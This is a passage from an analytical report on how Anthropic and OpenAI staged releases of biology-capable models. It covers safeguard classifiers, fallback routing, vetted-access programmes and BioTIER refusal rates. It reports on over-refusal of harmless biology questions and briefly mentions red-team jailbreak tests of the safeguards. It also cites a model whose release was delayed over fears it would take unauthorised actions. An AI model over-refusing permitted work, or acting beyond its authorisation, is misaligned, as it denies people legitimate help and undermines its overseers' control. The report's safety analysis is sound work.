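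Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 is better than this on the whole because it lists the evidence on both sides, but Anthropic does not explain how much weight it gave each item. Readers cannot tell, for example, whether Anthropic would have reached a different verdict if one of the five attack plans had contained no critical gaps.

Anthropic writes that third parties would ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, its policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reaching CB-2 would therefore not trigger a review by itself, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one in other cases. Anthropic also hires an outside organisation about once a year to check whether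 it followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

Anthropic's employees provide another check. At least 200 receive each Risk Report in full, and staff can report violations anonymously. They know far more than outsiders, although they also have a stake in the company's success. Some problems become public through employees or the company's own reviews. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

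### Rules that change before they apply

Companies can also rewrite a rule just before it affects them. Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026. Fourteen days later, it released Fable 5 and judged the underlying model against the new definition. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to protect models from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

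Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said the new CB-2 wording was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". On insiders, it argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a jailbreak was more likely to allow than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. That argument is plausible for CB-1, which concerns people with basic training, but weaker for CB-2, where a single well-funded team with a stolen model could be enough to cause harm.

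The wording of a threshold can decide whether a model meets it. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By June 2026 the test was whether a model could replace scarce experts throughout a project. Anthropic believed Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which might have been enough to meet the 2025 threshold.

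Frequent changes can strengthen a policy. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and some made it stricter, for example by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024, and the latest added the Tracked levels, which cover less severe harm than the Critical ones. Anthropic also records every change and publishes the new text, but it may do so on the day the text takes effect. Outsiders could see whether a change had altered the decision on the next model if developers gave longer notice or reported a verdict under both the old and the new wording.

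## How have developers staged releases so far?

Developers have mostly restricted models' biological capabilities rather than holding back whole models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards against biological misuse to new models and released them to the public immediately. In 2026, both companies began reserving some of their most advanced biological capabilities for vetted users. Anthropic offers one model with different sets of safeguards, while OpenAI offers life scientists a separate model. Both have since given more people access. When Anthropic announced its largest change, it reported how much less often it would interrupt biology questions, but not how many dangerous requests it might miss.

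### Precautions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, with public access from launch day. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company that serves the drug industry, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections at the same time. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could significantly help someone make a weapon, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. The new classifiers covered a narrow set of weapons-related requests, so most biologists could work as before.

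OpenAI took a similar step two months later. On 17 July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards for that level. In August it also treated GPT-5 as High, and made it available to free users.

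With GPT-5, OpenAI also described a special access programme for life scientists. OpenAI would review a customer's planned use, biosafety credentials and security controls before relaxing the model's refusals, and would not allow any work on weapons. The programme was an early form of the trusted access that both companies expanded in 2026.

Both companies restricted what the model would answer rather than who could use it. Few customers had any reason to ask the questions that the filters blocked, so the precaution had little downside. The downside grew in 2026, when Anthropic decided it had to block much more.

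### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic gave two reasons for a broader block when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks, such as predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. In August Anthropic also cited the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

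Anthropic launched a Mythos-level model before it had a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous research from ordinary biology. Rather than delay the launch until it had one, it used a cruder classifier and sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the rerouting on the day of the launch.

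The safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but the rate could be much higher for biologists. If 2% of all sessions concerned biology and every one of them triggered the classifier, the overall rate could still be only 2%.

The evidence in the launch announcement was stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks and writing code to exploit flaws, some of them combined with one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. For biology, Anthropic relied more on blocking almost every question, which leaves the classifier fewer fine distinctions to get wrong.

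Some of the limits at launch were unrelated to safety. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5, so it planned to include the model in its subscription plans only until 22 June and then charge subscribers separately for it. A US government order also interrupted access soon after the launch.

### How the classifier and the fallback work

Anthropic calls the switch to a weaker model a fallback. It works in four steps:

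1. A user sends a request to Fable. The classifier checks whether the request involves a restricted biology task and whether Fable is producing a harmful answer.
2. If the classifier finds neither, the user gets Fable's answer.
3. If it finds either, the system sends the request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user about the switch.
4. The less capable model responds under its own safeguards, which block a much narrower set of requests related to biological weapons.

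To train the classifier to recognize risky biology content, Anthropic first writes a set of rules, called a constitution, that describes what is restricted and what is permitted. It uses these rules to produce training examples, trains the classifier on them, and then tests for false positives, which divert harmless requests, and false negatives, which let restricted requests through. Anthropic also tests whether people can get restricted requests past the classifier by disguising them.

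Some requests are hard even for a person to judge, because medical research can involve dangerous substances. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic therefore sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmless, very probably harmless, dual-use and clearly harmful. It wants to stop all dual-use and clearly harmful requests. Because a classifier makes mistakes near the boundary, Anthropic also stops some very probably harmless requests as a safety margin. In June the margin was so wide that the classifier diverted many questions that were almost certainly innocent.

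A developer can narrow the margin by moving the cut-off, but that lets through more of the dangerous requests as well as more of the harmless ones. It can also train the classifier to tell the two apart more accurately, so a smaller margin gives the same protection. Anthropic says its August update improved the classifier's accuracy in this way.

A fallback is less frustrating than a refusal, because a student with an innocent question still gets a good answer. But it protects the public only to the extent that the fallback model is less dangerous, and that difference can shrink. By August, Fable's biology requests fell back to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was less capable in biology than Fable 5. Yet on Anthropic's updated virology test, Opus 5 scored only four points below Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5, and it did about as well as Mythos 5 on Dyno's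 RNA problem.

Scores in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggest that new Opus models can quickly catch up with older Mythos ones. On a protein-design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to a few vetted organisations three weeks before Opus 5.5. Protein design has many medical uses, and a higher score does not show that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous. But if the fallback model is nearly as capable as the restricted one, the public's protection depends mainly on the fallback model's safeguards.

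### What changed in August

After the launch, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, then retrained the classifier. Before releasing the new version on 7 August, it checked that the classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and dual-use research.

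With about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks, Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. It still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their research.

An example with invented numbers shows how an 85% cut in diverted requests could fail to help biologists. Suppose that users send Fable 1,000 biology requests: 900 everyday questions, 90 from professional researchers and 10 that are clearly dangerous. The first classifier diverts 900 of them to a weaker model, made up of 800 everyday questions and all 100 of the others. An 85% cut reduces that total to 135. If the new classifier still diverts all 100 research and dangerous requests, the number of everyday questions diverted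 falls from 800 to 35, but the researchers see no improvement.

The total would also be 135 if the new classifier diverted 40 everyday questions and all 90 research requests but caught only five of the ten dangerous ones. The 85% figure therefore doesn't show whether the public lost any protection. In its announcement, Anthropic gave no figure for missed requests and said only that the classifier still "generally" caught the content it should. To judge the change, outsiders would need the rates of wrongly diverted and missed requests, measured on the same requests before and after the update.

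Customers had also pressed for looser safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would ease the safeguards over time. Complaints are good evidence that a filter blocks too much harmless work, but they cannot show how much of that work a developer can safely allow.

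Axios reported the 85% reduction again on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1. The figure describes the August update, not a second cut, because Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* measures the reduction from the safeguards Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic kept its restrictions on research biology for the new model.

The August update also gives a rough check on Anthropic's claim that holding Fable 5 back for better safeguards would have delayed it by "weeks or months". The company released the improved classifier 59 days after the launch, so waiting for it would have left programmers and everyone else without Fable 5 for about two months. If Anthropic had waited until the public model could safely support professional biology, they would still have been waiting in November, when Fable 5.2 came out with strong biology safeguards.

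The wait might have been even longer than these dates suggest. Anthropic keeps records of Fable's use, partly to find harmless requests that its classifiers wrongly flag. Without a launch, it would have had far fewer real requests to learn from.

### Access for vetted life scientists

At the June launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join a trusted access programme "in the coming weeks". It planned to start with a small number of researchers from various life science organisations. They would use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards.

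Anthropic reported in *Expanding support for scientists* that the first participants had joined by 27 August, 79 days after the launch. On the same day, it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists worldwide. Laboratory heads at academic or nonprofit institutions had to verify their positions to qualify, and could then add the rest of their laboratories. But biologists and chemists with these subscriptions could still use only Opus models for their research. Anthropic evidently did not consider proof of a scientific job enough for access to its most advanced biological capabilities.

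By September the programme was called the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic had developed it with the US government, and at first made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of US organisations. IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only. In June Anthropic had planned to remove the biology safeguards for approved users, but it now offered them safeguards designed for professional research and development.

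When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it called the programme "recently expanded" and invited organisations doing biomedical research to apply. The programme therefore moved from invitations to applications within about ten weeks. It also covers Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that permit more biology than those on the public versions. This helps researchers whose work triggers the narrower filters on those models.

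Anthropic can also monitor users after approving them. It is introducing a system that stores the 30-day records of Mythos use on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and checks them automatically for misuse. If a conversation needs human review, the customer's staff will normally do it instead of Anthropic's. This protects unpublished research and trade secrets, but it relies on organisations to investigate their own employees.

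The case for expanding the programme rested on better control over users, not on evidence that the model had become less dangerous. That is reasonable if the vetting works. The best evidence that it does would be a record of what the first participants did with the model, including any attempts at misuse and whether Anthropic caught them. Anthropic's announcements in August and September included no such record.

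Anthropic also disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks. However, the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers.

### OpenAI's separate model for biology

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026 as a research preview for qualified customers. Organisations had to request access, and OpenAI decided which were eligible. It then widened access in several steps, by type of user and by country.

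On 29 May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme for biological defence. The programme gave access to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI argued that frontier AI should give such defenders a meaningful advantage.

OpenAI updated GPT-Rosalind on 3 June. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also opened access globally and that the drug maker Novo Nordisk had joined. The preview ended on 11 September, about five months after it began, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). Eligible organisations anywhere in the world could then use the model, and OpenAI's published prices took effect on 5 October. OpenAI still vetted organisations and did not open the model to the public.

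Price can exclude researchers who would pass any security check. On 15 October, in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, OpenAI introduced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories, which apply as a group. On 30 October, it published a system card addendum for the next version, GPT-Rosalind-6.

OpenAI supported the June expansion mainly with evidence that the model was useful. For example, GPT-Rosalind used 31% fewer tokens on genomics work than the general-purpose GPT-5.5. A drug company would want to know this before buying access, but it does not help anyone judge whether the vetting keeps out dangerous users.

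OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) reports tests of the model on medicinal chemistry and genomics, and also on tasks that bear on biological risk, including troubleshooting in virology. The addendum lists trust-based access as one safeguard alongside others built into the model and the surrounding system. It makes sense not to rely on vetting alone, because an approved organisation may have a malicious employee or lose control of an account.

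OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol differently. From 26 June 2026, it gave the general-purpose model to a limited set of organisations. This kind of limit applies to every subject, so a programmer outside the group has to wait as long as a virologist does, whether the developer is worried about biology, hacking or both. It protects better than an unreliable filter, since people without access cannot try to get around the filter, but most of the people it excludes have no interest in biology.

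Anthropic and OpenAI's different approaches affect how soon biologists get a new model. Anthropic's approved scientists use the same underlying model as the public, so the company can admit them on launch day, but the scientists waited up to 11 weeks for Mythos 5 while Anthropic set up its programme. OpenAI has to prepare a separate product, and published the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum eight weeks after the system card for its general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI opened its programme to organisations outside the United States in June, while Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations in September.

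### Separating biology from cybersecurity

Developers imposed several of the best-known restrictions of 2026 mainly because of the risk of hacking. The table lists the main reason for each limited release and includes earlier precautions for comparison.

| Release | Start | First users | Main concern | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | The public, with a narrow filter | Biological and other weapons | No limited stage |
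| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Paying subscribers, with biology safeguards | Biology | No limited stage for biology |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Cyberdefenders and providers of critical software | Cybersecurity | Public release of Fable 5 after about two months |
| GPT-Rosalind | April 2026 | Qualified life science customers | Biology | Preview ended after about five months, but vetting continues |
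| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The public, without most biology | Biology and cybersecurity | Most everyday biology opened after 59 days |
| Mythos models for life scientists | By 27 August 2026 | Invited US organisations | Biology | Open to applications by 9 November |

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that protect important software, and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Restricting access also kept the model's strong virology skills away from the public. But Anthropic chose the first users because they could find and repair software flaws, so the project provides little evidence about how to vet biologists or how early access helps them.

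When Anthropic announced the preview, it said it hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. By June it considered the safeguards good enough and launched Fable 5. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, which was at first the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Approval for security work did not include approval for biology. Likewise, participants in the biology programme keep the cybersecurity safeguards.

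Anthropic has also loosened the two sets of safeguards in different ways. Since September it has let Fable users look for software flaws but not write code to exploit them. It expected this and other changes to make the cybersecurity safeguards interrupt people programming with Claude about 60% less often per session. Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are separate tasks, so Anthropic can allow one without the other. In biology, where helpful and harmful work are harder to separate, it has so far drawn the line between everyday or clinical questions and professional research.

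In September 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it was concerned that the model might take unauthorised actions, so this delay did not arise from biology either. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September for the previous version, has more than 20 pages on alignment, including tests of whether that model obeyed restrictions and heeded warnings. OpenAI paused only the new model's release. It did not pause access to GPT-6 Astra or halt all further development.

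## What is lost when access is delayed or restricted?

Restrictions on biology have delayed researchers' access to the most advanced models by months and sent many ordinary health questions to weaker ones. The restricted models are good at an early step in drug design, but models that biologists can already use do it almost as well, and developing a medicine takes many more steps. The loss to any one project therefore looks modest so far. Nobody appears to have measured the total loss across medicine, which would grow if restricted models pulled further ahead of public ones.

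### What the models can do for medicine

Many medicines work by attaching to a protein, called the target, and switching it on or off. A minibinder is a small protein designed to do this. Designing one from scratch has usually taken a specialist weeks or months.

Anthropic has reported strong drug-design candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) gives more detailed laboratory results for a set of 15 targets. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview a long set of instructions, specialised design software and one or two days per session. Staff approved requests such as network access but gave no scientific guidance. The models chose where on each target to attach, ran the software and submitted 30 designs per target. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the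 proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and the models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported successful designs for all five targets tested. GPT-6.2 worked out the proteins' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code, although specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Onava, a protein company working with OpenAI, tested 322 designs, and 35 attached to their targets. According to a Japanese news report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 were for the same target.

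| Model | Set-up | Designs that attached | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All targets in one session | 22.6% | Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience |
| Claude Mythos Preview | All targets in one session | 26.7% | Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience |
| Claude Mythos Preview | One target per session | 35.1% | Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | A set of 12 targets | Nearly 50% | Two outside organisations |
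| GPT-6.2 | Five targets | 10.9% | Onava |

Anthropic says the usual success rate is 10–15%. The table does not reliably show which company has the better model, because Anthropic let Claude use specialised design software throughout, while OpenAI wanted to see how well its model could do without it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, well above GPT-6.2's rate.

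Outside laboratories did the testing in both cases, but the companies ran the projects and published the results. Adaptyv Bio writes that Anthropic chose the targets from Adaptyv's earlier contests and standard test sets. Anthropic compared its designs with entries to six of those contests. Pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* notes that Claude could see the human entries in four of them, although Claude was instructed not to start from existing binders.

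None of these proteins is close to being a treatment. Researchers still have to find out whether each one attaches only to its target, stays stable, has the intended effect and is safe. Anthropic adds that minibinders are not a standard type of drug, and that a strong binder is only the first step even for the standard types. Developing a new drug costs billions of dollars and takes more than a decade, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*.

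Even a short delay at the start of the long process of drug development can matter. Suppose a future drug will save 10,000 lives a year, and its designers have to wait 79 days for the model they need, as the first life scientists did for Mythos 5. If that wait makes the drug reach patients 79 days later, about 2,200 people who would have lived will die. But the wait may have no effect if the project would have spent that time looking for money or laboratory space anyway, and most early candidates never become drugs. Anthropic writes that many obstacles to faster drug development are matters of policy and operations, which a better model would not remove.

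### How much better is the restricted model?

A biologist who cannot use a restricted model loses only that model's advantage over the best one available. In Anthropic's protein experiment, this advantage was small. When each model worked on all the targets at once, Mythos Preview would have produced about eight working designs per 30, and Opus 4.8 about seven. Opus 4.8 also succeeded against TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, where Mythos Preview failed, though Anthropic does not know why.

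Public models can also do laboratory work that raises few security concerns. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the raw data from a contract laboratory's routine check of a compound. The model processed the two sets of measurements in 23 and 19 minutes and calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had taken four days, mostly because the sample was waiting its turn. For one of the two techniques, a chemist needed only about two minutes of hands-on work per spectrum.

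The gap may have been wider in later models. Mythos 5.1's success rate of nearly 50% is more than twice that of Opus 4.8, though the two were tested on different targets. But Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1, scored slightly higher on a computer-based test of protein design. If public models keep catching up this quickly, a restriction delays biologists' progress by a few weeks at a time.

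The closest thing to a measurement of lost research time comes from the exercise on viruses that infect bacteria. The graders' estimates imply that a team limited to Opus 5.5 instead of Mythos 5.2 would lose more than six days' worth of work in every 16 hours. The figure is rough because graders had to guess how long the work would have taken people, and it describes only one kind of project. Neither company seems to have compared real laboratories with and without access, which would measure the loss much better.

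### Who pays for the restrictions?

Ordinary users lost the least per question, but there were many of them. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported in August that Fable 5's safeguards blocked so many harmless requests that the refusals became a running joke, with one person saying the model still would not explain how babies are made. Most of these users still got an answer from the weaker model, so they mainly lost answer quality. Users also reported that harmless requests had stopped some sessions partway through a task, which wastes more time than a slightly worse answer.

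Professional biologists lost more, because Fable 5 continued to block their research after Anthropic relaxed its safeguards in August. Detailed testimony from them is hard to find. The Next Web's report does not name the users it describes or say how much work they lost. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers", but does not quantify the friction either.

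The programmes meant to help these researchers suit large institutions best. OpenAI's special access programme is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A university with a compliance office can document its biosafety and security controls more easily than a laboratory of four people. Small drug companies do not qualify for Anthropic's free and discounted subscriptions, which are for academic and nonprofit laboratories.

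Access has also depended on where an organisation is based. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reports that Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved US organisations even after the US government lifted its export ban. A vaccine laboratory in Nairobi or São Paulo could therefore have no way to apply, even if it were as careful as one in Boston. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind has been open to eligible organisations outside the US since June, which shows that a developer can vet foreign users.

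Computing costs would exclude many laboratories even if every developer gave them access. In the protein experiment, Claude could spend up to $10,000 per target on computing, more than the vast majority of protein designers can afford, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). Anthropic has since used Claude to make more than 30 open-source biology models run about four times as fast on average, and has published the improved code. If the whole budget were spent running such models, a similar project might now cost about $2,500 per target. That saving could help a poorly funded laboratory more than access to Mythos would.

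Carter recommends that access programmes apply transparent criteria consistently, and that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access responsibly. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees doubts that this will be enough for university laboratories that build their own biological tools. The academic explains that these committees reward published papers and open software, so they would give a scientist little credit for a tool that only vetted people can use. The scientist would also have to pay to keep the service running.

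Restrictions also make it harder for outsiders to check what developers claim. Anthropic published its prompts and data from the protein experiment, so anyone can examine the results, but only people with access to Mythos Preview can repeat the model's part of the work. OpenAI got most of its best computer-based results from an unreleased research model, so nobody outside the company can repeat them.

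Refusals can also spoil independent tests. When SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with older models on two sets of biology questions, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. They scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they did answer, but those scores are weak evidence of how they would have done on the rest. A model that refuses 90 out of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right scores 70%, but it might be able to answer anywhere from seven to 97 of the 100. SecureBio can ask a developer to switch off the safeguards, an option most university scientists don't have.

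### Errors in both directions

A safeguard can fail by answering a dangerous question or by refusing a harmless one. A developer could eliminate either kind of error by refusing everything or nothing, so a useful test has to measure both. BioTIER, which SecureBio uses for its regular checks on released models, does this with 542 prompts by 15 specialists with doctorates. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divide the prompts into three sets:

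- 249 prompts ask for the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to give to ordinary users and to most scientists.
- 149 prompts concern dual-use research. A model should refuse them for the public but answer them for vetted researchers.
- 144 prompts are harmless, although many come deliberately close to a dangerous subject. A model should always answer them.

Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models and checked whether each response contained what the user had asked for. They combined the first two sets into a single high-risk score. The table shows results for some of these models and for GPT-5.6 Sol.

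| Model | High-risk prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first run | 45.5% | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | 73.5% | Within about two points of the first run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 99% |

GPT-5.6 Sol erred mostly by answering high-risk prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly by refusing harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol answered about 135 of the 398 high-risk prompts and refused one or two of the 144 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 14 high-risk prompts and refused about 34 harmless ones. Eight Claude models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts, and no other developer's model did.

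These scores do not measure how much harm an answer could do. An incomplete or mistaken answer counts the same as a full and accurate one, so the score may overstate the danger of a model that gives many wrong answers. The high-risk score also counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success. That is right for the general public, but a virologist with a good reason to ask goes without an answer each time. Only trusted access can restore the legitimate research that the 149 dual-use prompts represent, however accurate the public safeguards become.

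### Must safety cost usefulness?

The results show that developers can make a model safer without an equal loss of usefulness. After Gemini 3.1 Pro's first run on BioTIER, Google added a filter that acts before a response reaches the user. The model then refused about 110 more of the high-risk prompts, while the number of harmless prompts it answered changed by at most three. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about two fewer high-risk prompts than Opus 4.7 and answered at least ten more harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* likewise concludes that the trade-off is real but limited.

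The last improvements in safety seem to bring the most refusals of harmless prompts. Every model that refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts also refused at least a tenth of the harmless ones, while most other models refused almost no harmless prompts. Marshall and colleagues found that the cautious models erred mainly on harmless questions close to a dangerous subject, and that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Students are more likely to ask conceptual questions, and the answers are usually less help to an attacker, so Anthropic's models might be able to answer more of them at little risk.

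Developers could also fix specific gaps in what models refuse. For each of the four models that refused the most high-risk prompts, a single subject, which SecureBio keeps secret, accounted for more than 40% of the remaining dangerous answers. A filter for that subject alone could block many of these answers without affecting questions about the rest of biology.

Even a small error rate can block many more harmless answers than dangerous ones, because so few questions are dangerous. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous. At the rates in the table, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards to Claude Sonnet 4.6's would stop about 30 more dangerous answers and block about 227,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 7,500 for each dangerous answer stopped. The true ratio is probably much lower, because borderline questions make up a far larger share of BioTIER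 than of what people normally ask. Even 7,500 slightly worse answers might be worth accepting to prevent one that could help start a pandemic, but not to prevent one that an attacker could find in a textbook.

Over-refusal can also be much worse than in the main study. In SecureBio's check in early October 2026, one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts. A developer that blocks most of a subject scores poorly on precision in this test, but may still prefer blocking to releasing a model whose safeguards it does not trust.

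### Does trusted access recover the benefit?

Supporters of restriction can reply that the scientists who most need a powerful model can apply for it, so society keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the risk. Whether this is true depends on how many of those scientists get access and how soon. If a programme covers 80% of the research that would benefit but opens 11 weeks into a year, it recovers about 63% of that year's benefit. If it covers 30% and opens at the same time, it recovers about 24%.

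By this standard, Anthropic's programme recovered little of the benefit of Mythos 5, because the company announced the first participants only five days before it released Mythos 5.1. For most of the time that Mythos 5 was Anthropic's best model, biologists outside the company could do little or no research with it.

Much of that wait came from setting up a new programme, which Anthropic won't have to do again. Vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2 as soon as it came out in November, and others could apply. Anthropic also lets any researcher apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but the credits don't give access to the restricted models. OpenAI's programme has gone further, offering access outside the United States after about two months and sponsored access for academic laboratories after six. Trusted access could recover most of the benefit for large, well-funded laboratories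 within a year or so, but there is much less reason to expect this for small ones.

The reply is weakest for work that protects people against disease, because defenders often need the same knowledge as attackers. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and Anthropic uses this example to explain why beneficial and harmful work are so hard for its classifiers to separate. In the protein experiment, one of the 14 targets for which Claude designed a working binder was a surface protein of the Nipah virus, which can be fatal to people. Such a binder might be a starting point for a treatment or a diagnostic test, but Fable 5 would not help the public design one.

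Delay harms defenders most during an outbreak. A laboratory that normally works on influenza might suddenly need help with an unfamiliar virus, and waiting weeks for approval would use up the time when a new test or treatment could do the most good. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes a similar conflict over biological data, which scientists need to share quickly and widely in an emergency. Developers can avoid much of this delay by approving public health laboratories in advance, as OpenAI has begun to do through its biodefence programme. However, the laboratories nearest to the next outbreak may be in countries that such programmes do not yet reach.

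Trusted access can let approved scientists past a model's filters, but it cannot restore knowledge that the developer left out of the training data. Everyone goes without that knowledge until the developer trains the model again. Marshall and colleagues recommend leaving out the most dangerous information, which protects the public even if someone steals the model or defeats its filters. But when developers withheld data on viral proteins from ESM3, a specialised protein model, it became substantially worse at tasks involving viruses, including any that a vaccine researcher might want it for.

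## Does one developer's delay help if others release?

A delay protects the public only until attackers can get the same help elsewhere. SecureBio estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by about four months. A delay of a few weeks can therefore still prevent some harm, but for most of a year-long delay, users would go without the model's benefits while attackers could get the same help from other models. OpenAI's policy allows it to lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor is careless, and Anthropic's policy no longer commits it to pausing alone.

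Whether one developer's delay helps depends on rivals' safeguards as much as on their timing. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with strong biology filters, attackers gain little and the delay still works. The delay loses its value if a competing model will answer dangerous questions. That model is most likely to be an open-weight one, because users can remove its safeguards.

The invented figures from the earlier break-even example show how much the timing of other releases matters. There, a six-week wait for better safeguards cost $600 million and removed 29 weeks' worth of risk, on the assumption that attackers had no substitute all year. Suppose instead that an equally capable model without safeguards appears partway through the year, and that the company's own model adds no risk from then on.

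| When the substitute appears | Weeks of risk the delay removes | Weekly chance of catastrophe at which the delay breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Not within the year | 29 | 1 in 48,000 |
| After 17 weeks (about four months) | 11.5 | 1 in 19,000 |
| After 6 weeks | 6 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After 2 weeks | 2 | 1 in 3,300 |

The delay keeps about 40% of its original value if the developer has a four-month lead, but very little if the lead is two weeks. With a two-week lead, customers could also switch to a competitor's model, so society would lose less from the delay than the company would.

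### How far behind are open-weight models?

SecureBio's four-month estimate covers capabilities in general, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. OpenAI's virology scores rose nine points in the seven months to November 2026, or about five points in four months. If the lag in biology is also four months, an open-weight model would have scored roughly 56% when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61%. A score of 56% is still far above the average for human virologists, so an attacker who had to use the open-weight model would lose little capability.

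The gap in safeguards is wider. On BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals, the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the high-risk prompts, while eight Claude models refused more than 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, did little better than the open-weight models until Google added a filter. But Google could add that filter for every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

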